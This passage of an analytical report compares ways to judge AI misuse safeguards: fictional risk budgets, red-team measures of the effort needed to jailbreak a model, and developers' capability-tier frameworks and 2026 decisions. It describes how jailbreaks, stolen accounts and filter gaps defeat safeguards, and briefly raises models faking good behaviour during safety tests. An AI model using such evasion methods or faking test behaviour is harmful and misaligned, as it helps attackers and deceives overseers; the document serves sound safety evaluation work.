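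Dividing the budget among companies is harder still. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which implies that developers have to share it. If society accepted 0.001 attacks a year from the whole industry and ten companies had comparable models, each would get 0.0001, and an eleventh company would reduce every share to about 0.00009. Aviation avoids this problem by setting its limit per flight hour, so a new airline doesn't reduce the limit for the others. But the number of accidents the rule permits grows with the amount of flying. A yearly limit on attacks would not grow with AI use, but someone would have to allocate the shares.

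### A fictional misuse budget

No published safety case for AI misuse appears to combine a tolerable frequency with credit caps like those in layer of protection analysis. The following example combines them for illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A company expects 2 serious attempts at a biological attack a year. Unrestricted help from its model would add 0.01 to each attacker's chance of success. Without safeguards, the model would cause 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 extra successful attacks a year. The tolerable frequency is 0.0001 a year, so the safeguards have to reduce the risk by a factor of 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200, which means they can all fail together in at most 1 in 200 attempts.

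The company has refusal training, classifiers, and account controls such as identity checks and bans. DNA suppliers also screen their orders. One analyst counts all four as separate layers. Another suspects that a well-written jailbreak may get past both the refusal training and the classifiers, so she counts those two as one layer and credits it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, whatever the test results.

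| | Counted separately | Grouped and capped |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 2 | 2 |
| Added chance of success | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refusal training fails | 0.1 | 0.1 (with classifiers) |
| Classifiers fail | 0.01 | – |
| Account controls fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Order screening fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Extra successful attacks a year** | **0.000001** | **0.0001** |

The separate count gives one extra attack in a million years, a hundredth of the target rate. The grouped count gives one in 10,000 years, which meets the target with no margin. Both analysts assume that their listed layers fail independently. The cap of 0.1 is the one process industries apply to ordinary control systems, and nobody has derived it from data on AI safeguards.

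The failure probabilities have to cover a whole campaign, meaning all of one attacker's attempts. If a jailbreak works on one request in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a probability of about 0.63 of succeeding at least once, so a company that enters 0.001 would understate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better still. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about phishing in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A criminal's first 100 failed emails help him write the next one, so an analyst who treats the emails as independent will underestimate the risk.

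The company must also check whether the experts assumed, when they estimated the added chance of success, that DNA suppliers would keep screening orders as they do today. If they did, the 0.01 already includes the effect of screening, and the factor of 0.5 counts it a second time. The company must then remove that factor, which raises the result to 0.0002, twice the target. Analysts at British fuel depots made a similar mistake when they counted a small workforce twice.

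### What the numbers make visible

Supporters value such a calculation mainly because it gives people something specific to disagree about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends defence in depth, which it describes as several independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails, others will still work. A developer could truthfully write that it has four layers of defence, and most readers would be reassured. To calculate the risk, the developer has to state whether it counts four layers or only three. In the fictional case, this decision changes the result a hundredfold. Somebody who expects 10 attempts a year instead of 2 can also see that the frequency would be 0.0005, five times the limit.

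The calculation also shows which safeguards the argument depends on. In the grouped count, losing the account controls would raise the frequency tenfold, to 0.001. Improving the classifiers would not change the calculated frequency, because the company already claims all the credit that the cap allows. Improving order screening so that it fails 0.1 of the time would lower the frequency to 0.00002. A reader might therefore advise the company to spend its next million dollars on helping DNA suppliers, even though it doesn't control them. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that numbers help a developer find the steps where AI adds most to the danger and deal with those first.

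Outsiders can check the work, and they need little special knowledge to do so. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, offers a case to practise on. His conference slides apply layer of protection analysis to a self-driving factory vehicle, and one scenario has the vehicle hitting something because its navigation has drifted from what it learned in training. He expects this to start 0.1 times a year and credits four layers:

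- Software that detects anomalies fails 0.1 of the time.
- A human operator who can override the vehicle remotely fails 0.1 of the time.
- A separate collision-avoidance system that uses laser sensors fails 0.01 of the time.
- An emergency stop button that an operator has to press fails 0.1 of the time.

The result is 10⁻⁶ collisions a year, a tenth of his target of 10⁻⁵. But Chambers notes that the anomaly detector may fail along with the navigation if both learned from similar data. Without credit for the detector, the frequency is 10⁻⁵, which just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button both need an operator. If the same person operates both, or two people on the same shift do, they count as a single layer under the rule that Bridges and colleagues use, and the frequency rises to 10⁻⁴, ten times the target. Readers can work this out in a few minutes because Chambers put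 his numbers and his doubts in one table. They couldn't have done so if he had written only that the vehicle had several diverse safeguards.

Writing down the limit before testing also makes it harder to move. A company that runs its tests first can decide afterwards that the result was low enough. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. The developer's result then either meets the limit or doesn't, and anyone could overturn that result by repeating the test.

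### The charge of false precision

The obvious objection is that the company made up the numbers. Nobody knows whether there are 2 serious attempts a year or 20, and the product of five guesses is still a guess, even if it looks like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues accept much of this. They don't claim that numerical methods are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise-looking ones.

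Supporters of a numerical budget reply that an estimate can include its own uncertainty. A developer can give each quantity a range instead of a single value, then combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results spread.

In the grouped version of the fictional case, suppose that four of the numbers are uncertain: the number of attempts, the added chance of success, and the failure probabilities of the model's safeguards and the account controls. Each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of its estimate. If the four errors are independent, the result has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of nine of the central estimate of 0.0001 attacks a year, or between about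 0.00001 and 0.0009. The average is about 0.00024, because the high results raise it more than the low ones reduce it. On these assumptions, there is an even chance that the company has missed its target of 0.0001, and the expected frequency is more than twice that limit. A company that looked only at its central estimate would conclude that it had met the target.

A safety margin deals with this. If the company aims for a central estimate of 0.00001, one-tenth of the tolerable frequency, the chance of staying within the limit rises from 50% to about 96%. To meet that target, its safeguards must together fail in no more than 0.0005 of attempts. The company could offer detailed help with biology only to scientists it has vetted, if this restriction worked as an additional independent layer that failed at most 0.1 of the time. Or it could remove dangerous knowledge from the model until unrestricted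 help added only 0.001 to an attacker's chance of success.

The 96% figure depends on the errors being independent. If all four numbers are three times too low, as could happen with the three numbers in the petrol-tank example, the true frequency is 81 times the estimate and a tenfold margin is far too small.

Sensitivity tests are simpler than simulations. The analyst makes one number worse at a time and sees when the conclusion changes. With no margin, the conclusion changes as soon as there are more than 2 attempts a year. With a tenfold margin, it holds even if the company has underestimated attempts by a factor of ten, provided its other numbers are right. Similarly, if a manufacturer can't validate an assumption that matters to the result, the FAA requires it to either build in extra conservatism or show that the uncertainty would not change its conclusion. The FAA doesn't treat its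 own limits as exact, and for the rarest failures it may accept a calculated frequency up to three times the limit.

Credit caps are useful when the data have flaws that statistics can't correct. Suppose testers run 300 campaigns against the classifiers and none succeeds. If real attackers resembled the testers, the company could say with 95% confidence that the classifiers fail less than about 1% of the time. But the testers used the tricks they knew, and the company would learn just as little from another 2,700 campaigns about tricks that nobody has invented yet. Under a cap, the company gets no more credit for repeating the tests and has to find a different kind of safeguard.

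A cap helps only if the layer reduces risk by at least the capped amount. If the classifiers and refusal training stop nobody, a tenfold credit understates the risk by a factor of ten. Caps can also undervalue an excellent safeguard. The FAA lets a manufacturer that built extra conservatism into its analysis of a new system relax that conservatism later using data collected in service, for instance by checking the equipment less often. An AI developer could ask for the same treatment, but it would need to detect the attackers who got through as well as those it stopped.

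New evidence can also count against the company. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from expert opinion and adjust it as data arrive. Suppose the company treats its experts' estimate of 2 attempts a year as worth one year of observation, and its monitoring finds 5 attempts the next year. The updated estimate is (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5 attempts a year. In the grouped version of the example, the estimated rate of attacks would rise to 0.000175 a year, and the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model. If the company had claimed only that attempts are rare, it could probably have kept that claim despite the new data.

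None of this addresses Bridges and colleagues' complaint that calculated frequencies below 10⁻⁴ a year are meaningless. The fictional target is exactly 10⁻⁴ a year, and the safety margin puts the central estimate at 10⁻⁵. A supporter can reply that the company doesn't need to believe the 10⁻⁵ figure, because it includes the factor of ten in case its estimates are wrong. That is a reasonable defence of having a margin, but it doesn't show that a factor of ten is enough.

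Even the FAA does not quantify every risk. It considers it infeasible to put numbers on pilots' mistakes, and it exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rule because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate their likelihood. Manufacturers must instead provide particular design features or demonstrate reliability. Another rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however rarely the manufacturer thinks it will occur. Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they surveyed (aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity, finance and submarines), and they want the same for AI. A developer could therefore use a risk budget and still accept some rules that apply however low it calculates the risk to be.

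### From the sum to a safety case

A calculation like the one above is not yet a safety case, because nobody has argued that the numbers are right. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to supply safety cases with material, not to replace them or be replaced by them. In practice, each number becomes a claim that needs evidence, and the developer also has to say what would defeat it. For the grouped version of the example, the claims might look like this:

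| Number | Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | There are at most 2 serious attempts a year | Past cases, account monitoring, expert surveys | The model itself encourages more people to try |
| 0.01 | Unrestricted help adds at most 0.01 to the chance of success | Experiments with and without the model | Real attackers are more persistent than volunteers |
| 0.1 | Refusal training and classifiers together stop nine campaigns in ten | Attacks by skilled testers | Somebody publishes a new jailbreak |
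| 0.1 | Account controls stop nine in ten of the rest | Attempts to register under false identities | Attackers buy stolen accounts |
| 0.5 | DNA suppliers stop half of those who remain | Test orders | One supplier doesn't screen |

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer claims that its AI assistant does not increase a class of risk above a threshold, here 0.0001 attacks a year. It supports this by arguing that the assistant poses no such risk except by helping novices along one pathway. A company whose model could also help experts would need a separate line for them in its risk budget. Clymer and colleagues also require that the testers be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than those protecting the released model. These conditions allow a developer to use a failure probability from the test in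 the risk calculation.

Their safety case also has to remain true after release. The developer commits to correcting the deployment within about a month of seeing that risk is rising towards the threshold. A yearly budget can be used to check whether a month is fast enough. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that completely defeats the refusal training and classifiers, while the account controls and order screening still work. The frequency rises to 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001 a year. One month at that rate uses about 0.00008, or most of the year's allowance. The other eleven months use another 0.00009, so the company finishes the year at almost twice its limit. If it closed the gap in three days, the jailbreak would use only about 0.000008. A company that had already added another layer with a tenfold credit could take the whole month and stay well within the budget, provided that the jailbreak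 didn't also defeat the new layer.

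## The case for measuring attackers' effort

A risk budget treats a safeguard as failing a fixed fraction of the time. Some security researchers would rather rate safeguards the way testers rate safes, by how long it takes to break in. The survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes Leversage and Byres's proposal to apply this rating to computers by estimating the average time an attacker needs to compromise a system. For AI misuse, this would mean measuring how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards and then asking how many would-be attackers would do that much work.

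### Failure per request and failure per campaign

The risk budget had to use failure probabilities for whole campaigns, because attackers can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.095 for 100 tries and 0.993 for 5,000. The developer could truthfully report that its safeguard blocks 99.9% of harmful requests, even though it would stop fewer than 1% of attackers who make 5,000 tries.

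The campaign figure therefore depends on how long the attacker keeps going. In the fictional risk budget, refusal training and classifiers together fail in 0.1 of campaigns. That figure depends on an unstated limit to attackers' patience and would be meaningless without one. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) starts from an abstract attacker who has infinite time and succeeds at every step, and then values each protection by how much it delays a real attacker.

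This idea goes back at least to *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993). Reliability engineers usually count failures over time, but a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak its defences. Littlewood and colleagues proposed replacing elapsed time with attackers' effort, which includes their money, time and skill. An engineer could then state the average effort needed for a breach, or the probability that the system withstands a given amount of effort. They left aside how much effort attackers spend in a year, because that depends more on the attackers than on the system.

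They also doubted that every try has the same chance of success. Someone who guesses among 1,000 passwords without repeating any is certain to find the right one by the thousandth guess, whereas 1,000 independent tries, each with a 0.001 chance of success, could all fail. Her failed guesses also have value, because she could sell the list of wrong passwords to the next attacker. Other attackers run out of ideas, and after that more tries hardly help them. The figure of 0.993 could therefore be too low for an attacker who learns and too high for one who keeps repeating the same few tricks.

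### How a developer measures effort

The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards describe a five-step process. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It then lists the safeguards, including those that deny dangerous users access and those that keep the other defences working over time. After that, it gathers evidence, partly from outsiders, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

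The last step is hard without a measure of what "sufficient" means. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asks what developers should measure and what threshold they should set. Risk models have often left out such a measure. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from AI-assisted hacking without modelling whether attackers can get past the safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks models by how much it would cost in dollars to defeat their safeguards. Clymer and colleagues instead measure the attacker's time and relate it to a yearly risk.

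Their hypothetical developer starts with a set of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write these to cover each stage of the pathway to an attack, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the defences to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer may use milder ones. It then has to argue that these are a fair substitute, for instance because it trains the model to refuse them just as thoroughly as the real ones.

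A red team, a group with a financial incentive to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer the requests. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer banned testers every time it caught them, they would spend much of the evaluation opening new accounts and little of it testing the other safeguards. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds time to their score for each loss. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a new account takes 20 hours to obtain,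 a tester who works for 50 hours and would have lost two accounts gets a score of 90 hours.

The test also has to account for patching. In the example, the developer patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request, could get the whole set of requests answered before the first patch. A real attacker would gain less in that time, because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers in 24 hours. The developer therefore also patches during the test whenever a tester has had three requests fulfilled.

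### From hours to added risk

The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. To estimate risk, it also needs to know how much time attackers are willing to spend and how much that time improves their chances of success. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate both. They consider only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

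Their formula for the risk that the safeguarded model adds is

*U* = *a* × *D* × ∫ [*s*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. A novice who spends time *t* succeeds with probability *s*(*t*) using the safeguarded model and *n*(*t*) using no model. The function *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers spend each amount of time, so the integral is the average increase in the chance of success. (The paper's equation for the risk without a model contains the success curve for the unrestricted model. This must be a slip, because it would make the added risk negative.)

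Nobody measures *s*(*t*) directly. Experts estimate *u*(*t*), the chance of success with the unrestricted model, partly from tests of its dangerous capabilities. The developer then shifts that curve to allow for the time spent on evasion:

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number of requests the attacker would make per day with an unrestricted model, and *E*(*r*) is the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If *Q* is 1 and each request takes two extra days, 30 requests take 90 days instead of 30. An attacker who has spent 90 days with the safeguarded model is then only as far along as one who has spent 30 days with the unrestricted model.

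The fictional company from the risk budget expects 2 attempts a year (the numbers are again invented). Its safeguards add two days to each of an attacker's requests, so everything takes three times as long. Attackers give up after one, three or nine months.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Chance of success with no model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
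| With the unrestricted model | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0106 |
| With the safeguarded model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0013 |

The unrestricted model would add 2 × (0.0106 − 0.0006) = 0.02 successful attacks a year, as in the risk budget. The safeguarded model would add 2 × (0.0013 − 0.0006) = 0.0014, which is still 14 times the company's limit of 0.0001 a year. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the safeguards cut the added deaths from 20 a year to 1.4.

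All the remaining risk comes from the most patient tenth of attackers. Those who give up after three months gain nothing from the safeguarded model, because evading the safeguards uses up all the time the model saves them. If the company strengthened the safeguards so that evasion took eight days per request, nine months would get an attacker only as far as one month with the unrestricted model. Their chance of success would be 0.001, compared with 0.003 without the model. A sensible attacker would therefore not use the safeguarded model, so the company should count the added risk as zero rather than negative. In practice, some risk would remain because a few people might persist for years.

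### Three policies and a claim tree

These estimates describe the safeguards on the day of the test, so Clymer and colleagues add three policies to keep the risk below a threshold *T*. The developer releases a model only if its estimated risk is below *T*. After release, red teamers keep testing it, sometimes for months at a stretch, and may use any jailbreak they can find online or buy. If the forecast shows risk rising above *T*, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access before that happens.

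The example allows one month for this correction. Clymer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary and use it as a placeholder for the time a real developer would need. To check whether one month is short enough, they simulate many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk passes *T* three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that needs one month to fix the problem would therefore have two months to notice it.

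The risk budget gave a more alarming result because it assumed that the frequency of successful attacks would jump as soon as somebody published the jailbreak. In the simulation, the frequency rises gradually because attackers still need time for the rest of the attack. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. If news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, the developer would have less than three months.

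The safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims:

- The assistant does not raise a given class of risk above *T*.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - With the safeguards and policies in place, its help along that pathway keeps the risk below *T*.
    - The developer will correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise towards *T*.
    - The evaluations give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
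    - That estimate is below *T*.
  - The developer will keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as the model is available.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that its estimates are cautious, which in turn depends on several conditions. The red team must be capable, the test safeguards must be no stronger than the real ones, and the test requests must represent what attackers would ask. The time penalty for bans and the inputs to the risk model must be cautious. The AI model must behave in the test as it does after release. Clymer and colleagues argue that current models could not reliably fake good behaviour during safety testing and are unlikely to have any goal that would lead them to help novices.

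### When effort and credit agree

The effort model calculates a safeguard's credit as the reduction in expected harm, whereas layer of protection analysis takes the credit as an input. The fictional safeguards cut the added attacks from 0.02 to 0.0014 a year. An analyst who entered a failure probability of 0.0014 ÷ 0.02 = 0.07 in a layer of protection analysis would get the same result.

The failure probability of 0.07 holds only for this mixture of attackers. With the same safeguards, it would be 0 if all the attackers gave up after three months, because the safeguards would remove all of the added risk. It would be about 0.1 if they all lasted nine months.

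The two methods also combine safeguards differently. One multiplies credits, so two independent layers with a tenfold credit each give a hundredfold reduction. The other adds up the hours, so two obstacles that each take 10 hours to overcome take 20 hours together, and the reduction depends on how many attackers last that long. Suppose one attacker in ten will work for more than 10 hours. If attackers drop out at a constant rate, one in ten of those will last another 10 hours, leaving one in 100, and both methods give the same hundredfold reduction. But people who have already spent 10 hours on a plot may be more persistent than most. If half of them last another 10 hours, one attacker in 20 gets through, and the second obstacle gets only a twofold credit, even though it is as difficult as the first and works independently.

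Multiplication is also right for a safeguard that stops a fixed share of attackers however long they persist. An identity check might come close if some attackers could never afford a false identity. In the effort model, Clymer and colleagues would count measures outside the company that make society more resilient as lowering either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does, without changing the time spent on evasion.

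### Experts, novices and red teamers

Measuring effort replaces only some of the guesses with data. The red team's curve comes from observation, but the estimates of the number of attempts, attackers' patience and their chances of success come from surveys of experts. In the claim tree, expert assessment is also the only evidence listed for the claim that the requests are representative and for the assumptions behind the risk model. If the experts in the fictional example had put the most patient group at 20% of attackers instead of 10%, the added risk would have doubled to 0.0028 a year, even though the red team's results were the same.

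Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to begin with systems that need only modest security, because only those suffer enough breaches to study. A safety case for mass-casualty attacks starts with systems that need very strong security, where there are few breaches to study. An earlier review cited in the 2019 survey concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis".

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but urge caution when a conclusion depends heavily on its details. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. For instance, it can set the number of useful requests a day at the highest value an attacker would need at any stage. They also warn that an overly cautious estimate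 could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Conservative inputs make it easier to defend a claim that the risk is below *T*, though someone still has to judge which values are conservative.

The focus on novices is a more serious limitation because it leaves out trained biologists, well-funded groups and anyone else who needs the model for only one difficult step. They may need to get only a few answers past the safeguards, so a delay per request would slow them down only slightly. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts.

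The safety case deals with this by stating the restriction to novices as an explicit claim, which holds only if experts who have seen the capability tests support it. The claim becomes harder to support as models improve. A developer whose model could help experts would need separate requests, time curves and attempt estimates for them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sketches a similar approach, with "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker.

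Red teamers have some advantages over attackers and some disadvantages. Clymer and colleagues give them several advantages. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them well for success, gives them no shares in the company, and replaces contractors who do much worse than the others. Red teamers can fulfil the easiest requests first, whereas an attacker needs answers in a particular order. They also learn the score of each answer they submit, while a novice attacker may waste weeks on a wrong one.

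But being better than the average novice may not be enough. In the fictional example, the most patient tenth of attackers accounts for all the added risk, so the developer needs to know how well the safeguards work against them. Attackers can also copy one another. If a red team needs 500 hours to find a jailbreak, that is the effort required of the first person who looks for it, and everyone who reads about it afterwards can get it in almost no time. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker could obtain a jailbreak separately from how much work it takes to use.

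Clymer and colleagues rely on continued testing to address this. Once a jailbreak appears online, the testers can use it too, and the measured effort needed for evasion falls. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price drops to what a novice might spend. These steps work for jailbreaks that people publish or sell, but not for one that an attacker finds and keeps secret. The time attackers lose to bans may be even less certain, since GovAI notes that today's evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model itself rather than others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

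The method depends on attackers needing many answers over a long period. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave such threats as an open question. If somebody with a universal jailbreak could do the damage in a few days, a response that took a month would come too late.

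## The case for capability tiers and expert judgement

Clymer and colleagues need experts to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist and how often they will succeed. The large AI developers instead use capability tiers in their published frameworks, and ask experts to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. People who favour this approach think nobody knows enough to state a yearly frequency of attacks.

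### Why developers start with capabilities

In a report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum describes two stages that its members typically follow. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

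Most published frameworks use nearly the same threshold for biology, according to a separate brief by the Frontier Model Forum. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The brief describes capability thresholds as easier to measure than limits on risk. A developer can watch novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model, but cannot similarly observe how often people will attempt an attack.

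The evidence about safeguards is more varied. Developers measure how many harmful requests a classifier catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. They hire red teams, pay outsiders for jailbreaks and continue monitoring after release. They test safeguards in combination, because safeguards that work separately can fail when combined. Many give their testers more than they expect an attacker to have, such as higher usage limits, so that the results err on the side of caution. No formula combines all this evidence, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give a red team's failure to break the safeguards against, say, a rumour of a new jailbreak.

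Safety engineers accept qualitative as well as quantitative arguments. Feakins and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of AI safety cases, expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because the systems are so unpredictable.

Anthropic tried a numerical margin and dropped it in October 2024. Its original policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would warn of a dangerous ability well before further scaling produced it. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The company now requires an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold.

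### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

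At the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers, checks on users who are exempt from the classifiers, payments for reported jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. The protections count as sufficient only if there is "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic recommends this test to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The policy doesn't specify a tolerable frequency of attacks, an expected harm or an amount of credit for each safeguard.

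Earlier versions listed the controls that each level required. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now specifies what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would eventually like third parties to judge these arguments. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

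Anthropic publishes its conclusions in a risk report every three to six months. Its policy page says that these reports "quantify risk", but the summary of the February *Risk Report* (2026) uses words, rating the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one attack in a thousand years or one in a million years.

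OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains in a comparison that High covers existing routes to severe harm and Critical covers new ones. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can write working attacks on well-defended systems using unreported flaws, or if it can meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

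A model rated High needs protection against theft and misuse, and the framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level. OpenAI describes its safeguards and how it tested them in a safeguards report, which an internal advisory group reviews before the company's leaders decide on release. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's levels and particular tests or numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, has sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether to accept a risk.

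Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, when a model reaches one, the company must have a plan to reduce the risk or suspend deployment until it has dealt with the problem. The levels for misuse describe in words how a model could help somebody cause severe harm. Each comes with a recommended level of security against theft, from a scale by the research organisation RAND. Feakins and colleagues note that the company has also adopted safety cases in its framework. The Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions no tolerable frequency of attacks and no credit for individual safeguards.

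### Two decisions in 2026

*CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, says Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its lower chemical and biological threshold. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. A news report carried by Webull said that by August the company was acting as though its models had crossed that threshold, but still did not think they could replace the expertise needed for novel weapons.

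Anthropic therefore needs a safeguards case for known weapons and an inability case for novel ones. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found that most of the inability argument rests on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model. The model failed to show good strategic judgement, generate expert-level ideas or give technical advice with the right degree of confidence. Such exercises take a lot of human work, and MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for the higher threshold since May.

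The wording of the threshold matters as much as the test results. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups making novel weapons. In May it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and the current version concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. A model could give real help to a well-funded team and still fall short of that. The revision may be an improvement, since it defines Anthropic's concern more precisely. But nobody can calculate how much more risk, if any, a model may now pose before the stronger safeguards apply.

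According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also revealed that one of the safeguards, Anthropic's classifiers, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by the lower threshold. Anthropic did not know about the gap when it published its February rating. ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the risk rating for known weapons rose as a result, though no higher than "low".

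A numerical case would have made it easier to see what mattered about this gap. Suppose the fictional company from the risk budget had left a similar gap, and its refusal training and classifiers, which normally stop nine campaigns in ten, stopped nobody who used it. Successful attacks would become 9% more frequent if 1% of attackers came in through the gap, and 5.5 times as frequent if half did. The increase therefore depends on the share of attackers who are contractors. But a company is unlikely to know that share, and would have to rely on its experts' opinion of how worried to be.

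OpenAI's decision concerned hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company's models went from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking exercises between August and November 2025. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach the High level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

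The speed of that decision is a good argument for tiers. OpenAI could act without knowing how many hackers would use Astra, or even being sure that the model was Critical. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company increased its testing of the safeguards and tightened internal handling of the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began work on a new version of its framework.

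On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold was preliminary, and that it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. Suppose a developer released a model like this in a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave the full capabilities only to a few vetted testers. Those restrictions might well be enough. But an outsider couldn't tell from the word "Critical" how often attempts to get past the refusals or steal a tester's account would have to fail for the release to be acceptable.

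### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

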